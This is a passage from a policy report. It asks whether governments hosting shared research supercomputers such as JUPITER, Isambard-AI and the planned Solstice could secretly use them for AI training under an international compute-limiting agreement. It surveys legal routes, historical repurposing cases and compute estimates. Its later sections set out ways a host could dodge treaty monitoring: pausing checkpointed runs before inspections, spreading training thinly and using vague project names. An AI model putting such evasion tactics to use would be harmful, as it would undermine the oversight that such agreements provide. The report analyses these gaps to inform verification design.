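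In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out that an executive order can't create new funding or legal authority. They also note that this order directs only the Department of Energy to take specific actions, and doesn't settle who may use the platform, how the department will vet them, or whether access will be broad or limited to national-security fields. Their caution applies most strongly to plans that need new money or other agencies' machines. The department needs no new authority to assign work to a supercomputer it owns, through a contractor it already directs.

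The Department of Homeland Security and the War Department (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) joined the Genesis Mission in 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). More than 15 agencies now take part, and the list of challenges has grown from 26 to 33, with national security among the additions. Homeland Security plans to work on software that supports critical infrastructure.

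Membership doesn't prove that the military has received time on any particular machine. The programme's first funding round also gave 342 organisations, including universities and companies, access to a shared platform, so the same system serves both outside researchers and security agencies. That mixture is awkward for a permitted-use tier because a foreign government might accept the platform as a place for fusion research and nuclear-waste treatment, two of the laboratories' current projects, while knowing that the Department of Defense had joined the programme.

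The government's ordinary routes to time on American university machines are narrower. The National Science Foundation can fund a new machine on condition that some of its time goes to national programmes, and federal agencies can apply for time or pay the university for it. The university could refuse a request outside those arrangements.

### The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource

The British government sets the policy for dividing time on the AI Research Resource. Outside users apply through public calls, while ministers have promised priority access for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. A 2025 government plan for AI proposed programme directors who could quickly give large amounts of computing time to projects of national importance.

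The division between these uses appears to depend on policy and funding agreements, with no statute fixing a share for outside researchers. The government could therefore increase its own share by changing the policy, but the University of Bristol, which employs the people who run Isambard-AI, would have to carry out the change.

The institute's priority access also shows why a tier's purposes would have to be defined carefully. Many governments would want an AI agreement to permit safety testing, but this work can involve running powerful models at scale and training them further to see what they can do. To an outside observer, this may look much like developing a new system.

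### Emergency powers

If a government has no share to use and the operator won't cooperate, it may be able to rely on emergency law. In the United States, the main such law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to put certain orders ahead of their other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities, when this promotes the national defence. Courts and agencies have interpreted national defence broadly. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

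The act would add little at Oak Ridge, where the government already owns the laboratory, but it would matter more at a university or a commercial cloud company. An order for computing time could in principle require the operator to put a government training run ahead of its existing users' jobs, though a university might argue in court that its research machine wasn't the kind of commercial service the act covers.

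In the United Kingdom, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers take over property through emergency regulations when a situation threatens serious damage to people, the environment or national security. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. A training run of several months would need repeated public renewals, so the Act would be a poor way to carry one out in secret.

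Germany has its own law for requisitioning property for defence, but Germany would have a weaker legal claim to seize JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine, than one it owned outright. The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities bars national authorities from seizing the Union's property without permission from the EU's Court of Justice, and the protocol normally extends to joint undertakings such as EuroHPC. However, Germany already has the national share of JUPITER and can use that without requisitioning anything.

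Emergency powers therefore expand a host's control most where its ordinary control is weakest. A government would be most likely to invoke these powers during a war or a severe crisis, when it might also have the strongest reasons to break an AI agreement.

The table compares the routes by who has to consent. "Alone" means the host doesn't need a foreign government or an international body to agree.

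| Route | Who decides | Time available | Can the host act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's share of a EuroHPC machine | Host country or consortium | At least 50% of a high-end machine; at least 65% of a mid-range one | Yes, outside a consortium |
| EU strategic project | Executive Director, Commission and Governing Board | Up to 10% of the EU's share | No |
| EU security or defence case | The Union | No stated limit | No |
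| Security project in the EU's share of a gigafactory | Governing Board sets the rules | Within the EU's share | No |
| State's share of a gigafactory | Participating state, under its agreement with EuroHPC | Proportional to its contribution | Largely |
| US mission and discretionary time | Department of Energy; laboratory director | Roughly 40% of leading machines | Yes |
| Genesis Mission platform | Energy Secretary, with the science adviser | No stated limit | Yes |
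| UK AI Research Resource | UK government and its research funder | Set by policy | Yes |
| Emergency powers | President or ministers | Depends on the order | Usually; EU immunity may protect EuroHPC's property |

### The operator's position

Whichever route a government takes, the operator's staff have to carry it out. A minister can sign an order to use 5,000 chips, but staff at the computing centre have to create the accounts, assign them a budget of computing time, reserve the nodes and decide which jobs run first. The same administrators normally do this for both university biologists and ministries, with the same tools.

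The scheduler then handles the ministry's jobs like any others, starting them when nodes are free or clearing nodes first if the administrators have given the jobs priority. Other users may see a longer queue or a notice that part of the machine is unavailable, usually without learning why.

Some centres operate national machines alongside EuroHPC ones. According to the recitals of the Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation, a hosting entity should separate the two functionally and, as far as possible, physically, so that running costs can be estimated and verified. This makes the accounts clearer, but one employer can still control the administrators of both kinds of machine.

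Staff can resist an improper order by asking for it in writing, consulting a lawyer or resigning. These protections are strongest when the order breaks a rule they can cite. If the ministry is using Germany's share of JUPITER, or the Energy Secretary is assigning work to a national laboratory, the administrators may have no such rule, because the request is lawful and setting up the accounts is part of their job.

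They also wouldn't need to falsify anything. They could record every node-hour correctly under a project name the ministry chose, and auditors carrying out the audits that EuroHPC requires of hosting entities could later find that the host had stayed within its share. The auditors could see how much time the ministry used, but they couldn't tell from a name such as "national language project" whether the ministry had fine-tuned a small translation model or trained a frontier one.

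## Have governments turned shared machines to state purposes?

Governments have moved supercomputers from open research to their own work several times, and have usually announced it. None of these cases was diversion, because there was no AI agreement for a host to break, but they show how long a change of use takes and how much of it an outsider can see. The evidence about Chinese machines, by contrast, consists of accusations by a rival government.

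### The Livermore machines

Sequoia, Sierra and El Capitan, three supercomputers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ran unclassified science before the laboratory assigned them to classified work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US nuclear weapons, pays for the machines. The United States stopped its underground nuclear tests in 1992 and now relies on computer simulations to check its ageing weapons.

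Sequoia had 98,304 nodes and ranked first in the TOP500 in June 2012, according to HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned, Making Room for El Capitan* (2020). Scientists used it for record-breaking unclassified simulations, one of which won the 2013 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award. In April 2013 the NNSA announced that the machine had finished moving to classified computing. Johnston's *Sequoia supercomputer transitions* (2013) reported that it was "now dedicated exclusively" to the agency's weapons-simulation programme. Sequoia was one year old at the time, according to Nextgov's *Supercomputer Now Focused on Classified Nuclear Deterrence* (2013).

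Sierra followed the same path with over 17,000 NVIDIA GPUs, which were much closer to the chips in today's AI machines. The laboratory accepted Sierra from its builders in October 2018 and expected classified production to begin early in 2019. insideHPC's *Sierra* (2019) reports that the machine spent "months" on an open science campaign before the laboratory turned it over to the classified mission. Neely (2019), in *Sierra*, lists earthquakes, the biology of cancer and the lifetime of the neutron among the campaign's subjects. I-Connect007's *Sierra Reaches Higher Altitudes* mentions both machine learning and simulation among the machine's planned capabilities.

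El Capitan is the most relevant of the three to AI. It has 44,544 AMD chips (Afifi-Sabet, *World's fastest supercomputer El Capitan goes online*), nearly twice as many as JUPITER, though JUPITER's are a different make. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) describes the AMD chips as "optimized for AI workloads".

The first of El Capitan's nodes arrived in March 2024. *El Capitan System Readiness*, a milestone report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, records that administrators got access in June, that the first users then joined on an unclassified network, and that the laboratory accepted the machine in October. *Wrap up* (Salem, 2024) reports that laboratory officials told reporters in December that the machine would enter the classified network in mid-March 2025. The laboratory's *El Capitan Systems LC User Meeting* (2025) gave users a starting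 date of 17 March and warned them that the file system would "start clean", so they had to copy any data they wanted to keep. The laboratory would then test the machine with a small group of early users and adapt the three weapons laboratories' programs to it, before full production in September.

| Machine | Size | Open period | Classified work | Sister machine for open work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
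| Sequoia | 98,304 nodes; 20 petaflops peak | 2012 to early 2013 | Move complete in April 2013 | Vulcan |
| Sierra | Over 17,000 GPUs; 125 petaflops peak | Some months from 2018 | Expected from early 2019 | Lassen, about one-sixth the size |
| El Capitan | 44,544 chips; 2,790 petaflops peak | Mid-2024 to March 2025 | Move due from 17 March 2025; production due in September | Tuolumne |

El Capitan's schedule allowed about five months between acceptance and the start of its move to another network, and another six before production use. A host that wanted to train an AI model could probably act faster, because much of this time went to security, testing and adapting old programs. It could leave the machine on its existing network and have the administrators give the new job priority.

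Outsiders could still learn some facts about the machines after they moved. Sequoia ranked tenth in the public ranking in November 2018, more than five years after its move, and HPCwire reported the day in January 2020 when the laboratory switched it off. A foreign analyst would have known where the machine was, roughly how fast it was, which programme used it and when it stopped, but couldn't have seen the list of jobs. A ranking score comes from a benchmark, a standard test that the machine's staff run and submit, so it doesn't show what the machine does on other days.

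Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory keeps its open and classified machines in separate computing environments and admits users according to their clearance or affiliation. Outside scientists who had worked on Sierra could apply to use Lassen instead, but working on Lassen would have given them no knowledge of Sierra, which was six times its size.

This history gives critics of a permitted-use tier only limited support. The laboratory lent scientists a weapons computer for a while, which is quite different from taking a civilian computer away from them. The NNSA bought all three machines for weapons work and said so from the start, so the laboratory broke no promise when it ended open access. The open period was also partly a trial of new hardware.

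The history shows that the same chips can do both unclassified and classified work after a change of network and software. In January 2025 El Capitan was running unclassified work, so a treaty that listed machines by their current use could have admitted it to the tier. By the end of March it would have been on a classified network, with the same name, address and chips. The drafters would need a rule for removing a machine from the list, and probably a duty to give notice before a machine moves to a classified network.

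### US accusations against Chinese centres

China has a network of national supercomputing centres that serve universities, institutes and companies. In 2015 and 2021 the US government put seven of them on its Entity List, claiming that they were involved in nuclear or military work. American companies need a licence to send certain goods to the foreign organisations on this list.

The first restrictions concerned Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, both built by China's National University of Defense Technology. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, had 16,000 nodes and was then the fastest ranked computer in the world, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *China's Tianhe-2 is the new world champ of supercomputing*. In February 2015, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, put the university and the supercomputing centres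 in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on that list. The bureau wrote that the university had used American chips to build the two machines, which "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

The restrictions immediately disrupted China's plan to raise Tianhe-2's speed from about 33 petaflops to more than 110. Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades* reports that the upgrade depended on new Intel chips. An Intel spokesman told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that the Commerce Department had ordered the company to stop shipments until it had a licence, and then refused to grant one. Xinhua's *Experts blast U.S. for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China* (2015) dates that order to August, six months before the bureau published its rule.

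In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security added four more centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, along with three Chinese chip designers. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the bureau accused the seven of activities that support China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In 2015 the bureau had promised to review licence applications for the Chinese bodies case by case, but in 2021 it adopted a presumption of denial.

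These centres also had civilian users. The bureau's address for the Guangzhou centre is on the campus of Sun Yat-sen University, and one of its addresses for the Zhengzhou centre is a university institute of drug research. The Wuxi centre houses Sunway TaihuLight, a machine with about 41,000 nodes that led the world ranking in 2016 and 2017. Chinese researchers won the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize with an atmospheric simulation run on it. *Blocking of chip exports could backfire* (Welitzkin, 2015) mentions climate studies as a use of machines like Tianhe-2. If the accusations are correct, these centres ran weapons or military work alongside public science.

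The US government published very little evidence for them. The 2015 rule has two sentences on the two machines and doesn't identify a program, a user, a date or a share of computing time. The 2021 rule makes a single accusation against seven bodies, and its "and/or" wording leaves unclear whether the Wuxi centre, say, worked on nuclear weapons or helped the army in some other way. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement of the decision, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), quotes the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, as saying that supercomputing was vital for developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons. That is true of supercomputers in general but doesn't show what any of these centres did.

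A committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can list a centre by majority vote without proving that it has done weapons work. The committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the centre has taken part in activities contrary to US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It may have seen good classified evidence, but a foreign reader of the rule can't assess that evidence.

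The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) is more specific. It states that Sugon, a Chinese computer maker, had publicly acknowledged military uses of its machines, and that a research institute of the People's Liberation Army owned a computing institute in Wuxi. An outsider could try to check both claims, but neither shows what jobs ran at a national centre. Similarly, nobody disputes that a military university built Tianhe-2, but the university may not be the machine's main user.

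In China's official response, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on April 9, 2021* (2021), the spokesman neither admitted nor denied that the centres did military work. He accused the United States of abusing the idea of national security to hold back Chinese technology, and promised countermeasures. After the first restrictions, China had also required export licences for its own supercomputing hardware from August 2015, citing national security without giving details, according to *High performance computing* (2015).

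The claim that these centres did nuclear or military work therefore rests on one government's accusation against another. It is plausible, since the United States uses its largest computers to simulate nuclear explosions and China has the same reasons to do so. Such simulations would not have broken a treaty, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state. The United States objected to the use of American chips for such work.

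For an AI agreement, the episode is better evidence about whether diversion can be detected than about whether it occurs. The United States had large intelligence services and a strong motive to expose these machines, but it told the public only that they were "believed" to do weapons work. If a similar accusation arose under an AI agreement, China would probably deny it or change the subject, as it did here, and the other members would have to decide which government to trust.

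### The switch to COVID-19 research

The pandemic better shows how fast a host can act when the staff agree with it. On 22 March 2020, eleven days after the World Health Organization first called COVID-19 a pandemic, the White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. It brought together the Department of Energy's laboratories, the National Science Foundation, NASA, universities and companies such as IBM, Google and Microsoft. The first members offered 16 systems with a combined speed of about 330 petaflops, and membership later passed 40.

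Researchers sent the consortium a short proposal. A panel of experts judged it, usually within days, and matched it to a machine. This process takes NAIRR up to three months. In February, two researchers at Oak Ridge had already used Summit, the laboratory's largest computer at the time, to screen about 8,000 compounds for any that might block the virus.

Japan moved just as quickly with an unfinished machine, the Fugaku supercomputer at RIKEN, a government-funded research institute in Kobe. On 7 April 2020, the day the prime minister declared a state of emergency in Tokyo and six other prefectures, RIKEN and the education ministry opened the completed part of Fugaku to COVID-19 research. The ministry chose the first projects in consultation with RIKEN. One team tested about 2,000 existing drugs in simulation, and another modelled how droplets from coughing and speech spread through offices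 and trains. Fugaku opened to ordinary users in March 2021, roughly as planned.

A government can therefore change a supercomputer's priorities in days or weeks, without new chips or a new network. El Capitan's move took much longer because the laboratory also had to put the machine behind a security barrier.

But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Nearly everyone wanted the work done, including the staff and most of the users whose own work had to wait. Governments advertised it and scientists published the results. Officials who tried to take over a machine for a secret training run would have none of this goodwill, and some administrators might refuse, so the speed of 2020 shows only how quickly a host can act with willing staff. The consortium also kept its scientific review while the government set the overall priority. Vetting can continue normally after a host has redirected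 a machine, so the fact that it is working isn't evidence that the host has left the machine alone.

### Defence work on civilian AI machines

Since 2025, the question of military use has arisen for the European supercomputers that governments built for civilian research. The changes so far have been to rules and funding, and they have been public.

The European Union's 2025 regulation on defence investment refers to a white paper of 19 March 2025 on European military readiness, which called for more defence spending from the EU budget. The European Parliament's position on the regulation, according to its own summary, was that the Digital Europe Programme, which helps pay for EuroHPC's machines, should "support and accelerate dual-use projects", meaning projects with both civilian and military applications. Ten months after the white paper, the Council removed the civilian focus from EuroHPC's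 general rule on purposes, which was less than five years old.

Resilience Media's *Europe Revs Up to Re-Arm* reports that some members of the European Parliament wanted to go further and direct part of the investment in AI training sites towards AI for defence. The article says the EU had conceived these sites to help start-ups and the wider economy, and that reserving some of them for defence would be "a big gear change". The final regulation did not reserve any sites for defence.

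Public descriptions of the sites have stayed mostly civilian. When EuroHPC JU announced the January 2026 amendment, it said gigafactories would serve "European researchers, startups, and industrial partners". That is accurate, but the same amendment also requires access rules for security projects in the EU's share. A foreign official would have to read the regulation as well as the announcement to learn which uses a gigafactory permits.

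Many German universities adopted "civil clauses", promises to do research only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law forbidding these clauses at its public universities, on the grounds that Germany's armed forces needed access to research. A civil clause at a university that ran a supercomputer would have given staff a rule to cite against a military request. The Bavarian law shows that a host government can remove such a protection through ordinary legislation, without interfering in how the machine is run.

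France has instead planned a separate machine for military AI, as Ruitenberg (2024) describes in *France preps Europe’s fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*. This is some evidence against the idea that defence ministries will take over research machines whenever they can. Secrets are harder to protect on a computer shared with hundreds of outside users, so a ministry with enough money may prefer its own. But a research machine's chips are already installed, and a government in a hurry might not want to wait for a new machine.

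Neither the War Department's membership of the Genesis Mission nor the European laws and announcements identify a particular military project on a civilian machine. The European measures show that lawmakers want to make room for such work and could relax a civilian rule within a year. The absence of a named project is weak evidence that no such work has taken place, because EuroHPC's rules don't require a host to publish the projects it runs in its own share.

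## How much AI training could a host do on its own machine, and would it want to?

A host's freedom to use its own machine matters to an AI agreement only if the machine could train a large model before anyone noticed. Four numbers give a rough estimate:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because faulty parts interrupt long runs. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,000 chips of the same generation as JUPITER's. A less experienced supercomputing centre might do worse, so 35% is a reasonable assumption.

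### Chips, speeds and dates

The peak speed in the formula must be the speed for AI training, not the 64-bit speed in the TOP500 ranking. The heise online article *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer* lists 16-bit numbers as a training format, and NVIDIA rates each chip in JUPITER and Isambard-AI at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Using JUPITER's 64-bit peak instead would underestimate its training capacity by a factor of about 19.

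Advertised AI speeds are misleading in the other direction. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* gives a speed of over 21 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second for 5,280 of the machine's chips, or about 4 × 10^15 each. That speed apparently assumes the same zero-skipping shortcut as JUPITER's advertised speed. Leaving out the shortcut halves the per-chip figure, and moving to 16-bit numbers halves it again, to about 1,000 trillion, close to NVIDIA's 989 trillion.

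Isambard-AI went live in July 2025 (The Next Web's *Britain just launched its top supercomputer. Here’s how it ranks globally*, 2025). It has 5,448 chips in 1,362 nodes (University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*). The whole machine could perform about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in one day (5,448 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 86,400).

JUPITER is also running, and NVIDIA counts 18 teams based in Germany and 15 European teams among JUPITER's first users. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who publishes notes on large machines, lists 5,884 nodes with four chips each, for a total of 23,536 chips. This is 2% fewer than the usual round figure of 24,000. With 24,000 chips, JUPITER could perform about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

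Solstice doesn't exist yet. The Department of Energy gave no delivery date when it announced the machine, according to E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists both Solstice and the smaller Equinox as "in the planning stages". In July 2026 the laboratory was still asking companies how to build, run and pay for a large AI supercomputing centre on its site. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) gives the planned size as 100,000 GPUs, the same as Solstice, though the centre may be a separate project.

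Solstice's speed is therefore also an estimate. NVIDIA expects Solstice and Equinox together to deliver 2,200 × 10^18 operations per second, according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy’s Largest AI Supercomputer*. That is 2 × 10^16 for each of their 110,000 chips. The figure is probably for 4-bit numbers with the zero-skipping shortcut, so the 16-bit speed would be an eighth of it, or 2.5 × 10^15. Solstice could then perform about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Equinox, with a tenth as many chips, could perform about as much as JUPITER.

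The department does have a new AI machine in operation. Lux, at Oak Ridge, opened to scientific users in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reports that it has over 4,000 AMD chips and can perform 20 × 10^18 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At half that speed for 16-bit work, it could perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a day. But AMD gets about half of its time under a partnership with the department. The other half, which supports the Genesis Mission, has slightly less capacity than Isambard-AI.

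| Machine | Status | Chips | FLOP per day | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Running | 5,448 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 6 days | 61 days | 614 days |
| Lux | Running | Over 4,000 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 3 days | 33 days | 331 days |
| JUPITER | Running | About 24,000 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 33 hours | 14 days | 139 days |
| Solstice | Planned | 100,000 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 3 hours | 32 hours | 13 days |

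These times assume the whole machine is training one model. Operators can devote most of a machine to a single job, as Jülich's staff did for JUPITER's first TOP500 score. According to Lockwood, that benchmark used 4,650 nodes, 79% of the system, for 1 hour and 47 minutes.

The times also depend on the assumed numerical precision and utilisation. JUPITER's operators would need 24 days to reach 10^25 FLOP at only 20% utilisation, but about five days if they trained with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. An outside analyst could use public information to estimate JUPITER's capacity to within a factor of a few, but couldn't predict the length of a run to the day.

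### What would those totals mean?

As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^25 FLOP.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much lower limit. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Negotiators could change these thresholds.

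On JUPITER, a training run would cross the lower threshold in 20 minutes and the upper one, 10^24 FLOP, in about 33 hours. In the time taken by the benchmark run that Lockwood describes, a training job on the same nodes would have used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Even a run on DeltaAI, an American university machine with 456 chips, could break the ban, since it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days.

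Some models that anyone can download also exceed the upper threshold. Scher and colleagues cite training compute estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. JUPITER could match either total within a week and Isambard-AI in about a month.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total poses "systemic risk". Developers may still train such models, but they take on extra duties such as safety testing and incident reporting. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research and AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it might not apply to a host's own project.

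Germany could pass 10^25 in 14 days with all of JUPITER, or in 28 days with half of it, the minimum share that the EU leaves to the host. A host's share of a future gigafactory would be smaller but could be even faster. If the 12,750 to 17,000 processors calculated earlier were as fast as Solstice's, the host would need about eight to ten days to reach 10^25 and 78 to 104 days to reach 10^26.

Frontier models have used much more compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from public evidence that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Newer models have probably used more, but developers seldom publish their totals. Solstice could match Grok 4's total in 66 days, but JUPITER would need nearly two years, by which time its model would be out of date.

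The Council of the European Union likewise expects the next generation of frontier models to need gigafactory-sized sites. JUPITER is therefore large enough to break either Scher and colleagues' limit or a limit set at the EU's threshold, but too small to train a leading model from scratch in a useful time.

### Why a yearly report comes too late

If an operator reported to an AI agreement's secretariat only once a year, a host could use JUPITER for a 10^25 run in January and have the finished model for eleven months before the report was due. Even an honest report would come too late for anyone to undo the result, because the host could already have copied the model onto one portable drive and taken it elsewhere. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

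Occasional visits would have a similar problem. An inspector who arrived on one random day a year would have about a 4% chance of finding a 14-day run in progress. Monthly visits would be more likely to catch it, but a host that knew the dates could fit the run between two of them. Developers also save their progress regularly to recover from faults, so the host could stop the run before a visit and resume it afterwards.

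At the lower limit of 10^24, the host could finish the run on JUPITER over a weekend. Somebody would have to monitor the machine continuously to catch such a run in progress. Inspectors could instead try to detect the run afterwards from records that the host couldn't alter. That might deter a host that feared exposure, but it wouldn't prevent the training.

Spreading a run over a longer period would make it less conspicuous. A tenth of JUPITER, about 2,400 chips, could reach 10^25 FLOP in 139 days, and most other users might notice only slightly longer queues. A monitor that raised an alarm only when one job occupied most of the machine would miss this run. To apply a FLOP limit, inspectors would have to add up the compute from all the jobs used to train the same model, including any on other machines.

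### What a FLOP total leaves out

Even an accurate total for each training run would miss some uses that an agreement might want to restrict.

One option is to train an existing model further. The host could download DeepSeek-R1 and use a few hours of JUPITER's time to adapt it to find weaknesses in software. A comparatively small amount of extra training can change a model a lot. DeepSeek made R1 by adding reasoning skills to an earlier model, using only a few per cent of the computing that had gone into the earlier model.

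If the agreement counted only new training, the host could improve a powerful model while staying far below the 10^24 limit. If it also counted the original training, as the EU's cumulative threshold does, a biologist who slightly adjusted R1 to read research papers would break the limit. Drafters would probably need a separate rule for further training, based partly on what the model learned to do.

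A host could also run many copies of a finished model, which would add nothing to a total of the computing used for training. If each copy needed 16 chips, JUPITER could run 1,500 copies at once, and each could work on several tasks. A government could use them to search for software flaws, analyse intercepted messages or do research on better AI.

Running models is already an ordinary use of public machines. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes a service that gives researchers access to a range of language models on the laboratory's systems. An inspector who saw hundreds of chips running a language model could not assume that anything was wrong. The line between running a model and training it is also unclear, because some training methods have a model attempt thousands of problems and then train it on the successful attempts, and the attempts may use most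 of the computing.

Another problem is that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what a developer can achieve with the same amount of computing, as Scher and colleagues note. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months, with wide uncertainty. If that pace continued for three years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as about 2.3 × 10^25 does now.

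Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Without the restrictions on research, an agreement would have to keep lowering its limit on training runs, and smaller and smaller research machines would be able to reach it.

### Would a state choose a research machine?

A government that wanted a frontier model today would have better places to train one than a public supercomputer. By 2025, xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis had about 200,000 AI chips, over eight times as many as JUPITER, and companies have since built larger sites. These companies also have the training data and staff who have experience with very large runs. A research centre would have to acquire the data and the staff while keeping thousands of outside users away from part of its machine.

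Idaho National Laboratory's *About the Genesis Mission* puts the combined speed of the Department of Energy's supercomputers at over 4 × 10^21 low-precision operations per second and their combined power at about 230 megawatts. The speed total probably includes planned machines, because Solstice and Equinox would account for more than half of it. Some single commercial sites draw more than 230 megawatts. JUPITER drew about 16 megawatts in its benchmark run, according to TOP500.

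Governments with secrets to protect can also build their own machines. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes two that the US nuclear-weapons agency plans for Los Alamos, which will use a newer generation of NVIDIA chips than Solstice. The agency already has El Capitan, which university researchers are not waiting to use. On the same assumptions as before, it could perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day, nearly twice JUPITER's capacity.

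This objection is convincing as long as there is no agreement, but an agreement would cap and monitor the clusters that a government would otherwise prefer. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members of the agreement would locate AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners used them. If negotiators applied this monitoring to commercial and military clusters but left research machines to their access programmes, a host that wanted to cheat might well choose a smaller research machine without inspectors over a larger cluster with them.

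That reply holds only if the agreement really covers military machines. Inspectors would find a nuclear-weapons laboratory much harder to enter than a university, and negotiators might exempt the laboratory. The United States could then train its secret model on El Capitan, and closer checks on Lux would achieve little. Negotiators would need to know that the agreement had no larger gap elsewhere before spending much effort on the research tier.

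A host's incentive to break an agreement also depends on which models it already has. If the agreement froze training but let countries keep existing models, a 10^25 FLOP training run from scratch on JUPITER would probably produce a model weaker than the best models of 2025, which Germany could rent without breaking the agreement. The host would gain more by improving a strong existing model, or by using newer methods that get more capability from the same amount of computing.

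Secrecy would also reduce the gain. The Council gives economic reasons for wanting frontier models, predicting that regions able to develop and use them at scale will "lead in global innovation". But a government couldn't sell a forbidden model or openly share it with its companies without revealing the breach. It could still use the model for intelligence, cyberattacks or military planning, so diversion would appeal most to a government that valued those uses highly.

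For the United States, the objection holds for machines the size of Lux or Isambard-AI. American companies and weapons laboratories have far more capacity, and a secret run on a small research machine would add little to what they already know. But Solstice could match the estimated total training compute for Grok 4 in about two months, so the reply would apply to it if an agreement put company and military clusters under close monitoring.

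China is harder to judge. TOP500 (2026) ranks LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, first, at 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine uses a Chinese processor, the LX2, and outsiders can't tell from this benchmark how fast it could train an AI model. At the benchmark speed it would perform about 1.9 × 10^23 operations a day, close to Isambard-AI's figure, but its training capacity could be much higher. China also has large AI companies that the government can influence, so the objection has some force there too, at least while their clusters remain unmonitored.

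The reply is strongest for countries such as Germany and the United Kingdom, which have powerful research machines but fewer large AI companies. JUPITER and Isambard-AI are among the largest AI machines that their governments can direct. Under an agreement, a British official who wanted to adapt a powerful model in secret might have no better option than Isambard-AI in Bristol. Other members would therefore have reason to ask for checks on the machines as well as on their users, even though this wouldn't make either country likely to cheat.

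The agreement's limit also determines which machines are worth checking. At 35% utilisation, one chip of JUPITER's generation performs about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A host would need about 90 such chips to reach 10^24 FLOP within a year, 900 to reach 10^25 and 9,000 to reach 10^26. With a limit of 10^25, negotiators could reasonably leave DeltaAI and Vista to ordinary user vetting, provided the host couldn't move a partly trained model from one small machine to the next. With a limit of 10^24, both machines would need closer attention.

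## What have other treaties done when the state itself runs the permitted facility?

Earlier treaties have covered research reactors, germ laboratories and plants that make small batches of nerve agent. All of these have lawful uses, and the government that promises to keep to those uses often runs the facility and employs its staff. Some agreements relied on that promise alone, while others required inspections inside the facility. Several exempted defence work, sometimes so broadly that the rules did not cover the most worrying sites.

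### CIRUS: a promise of peaceful use

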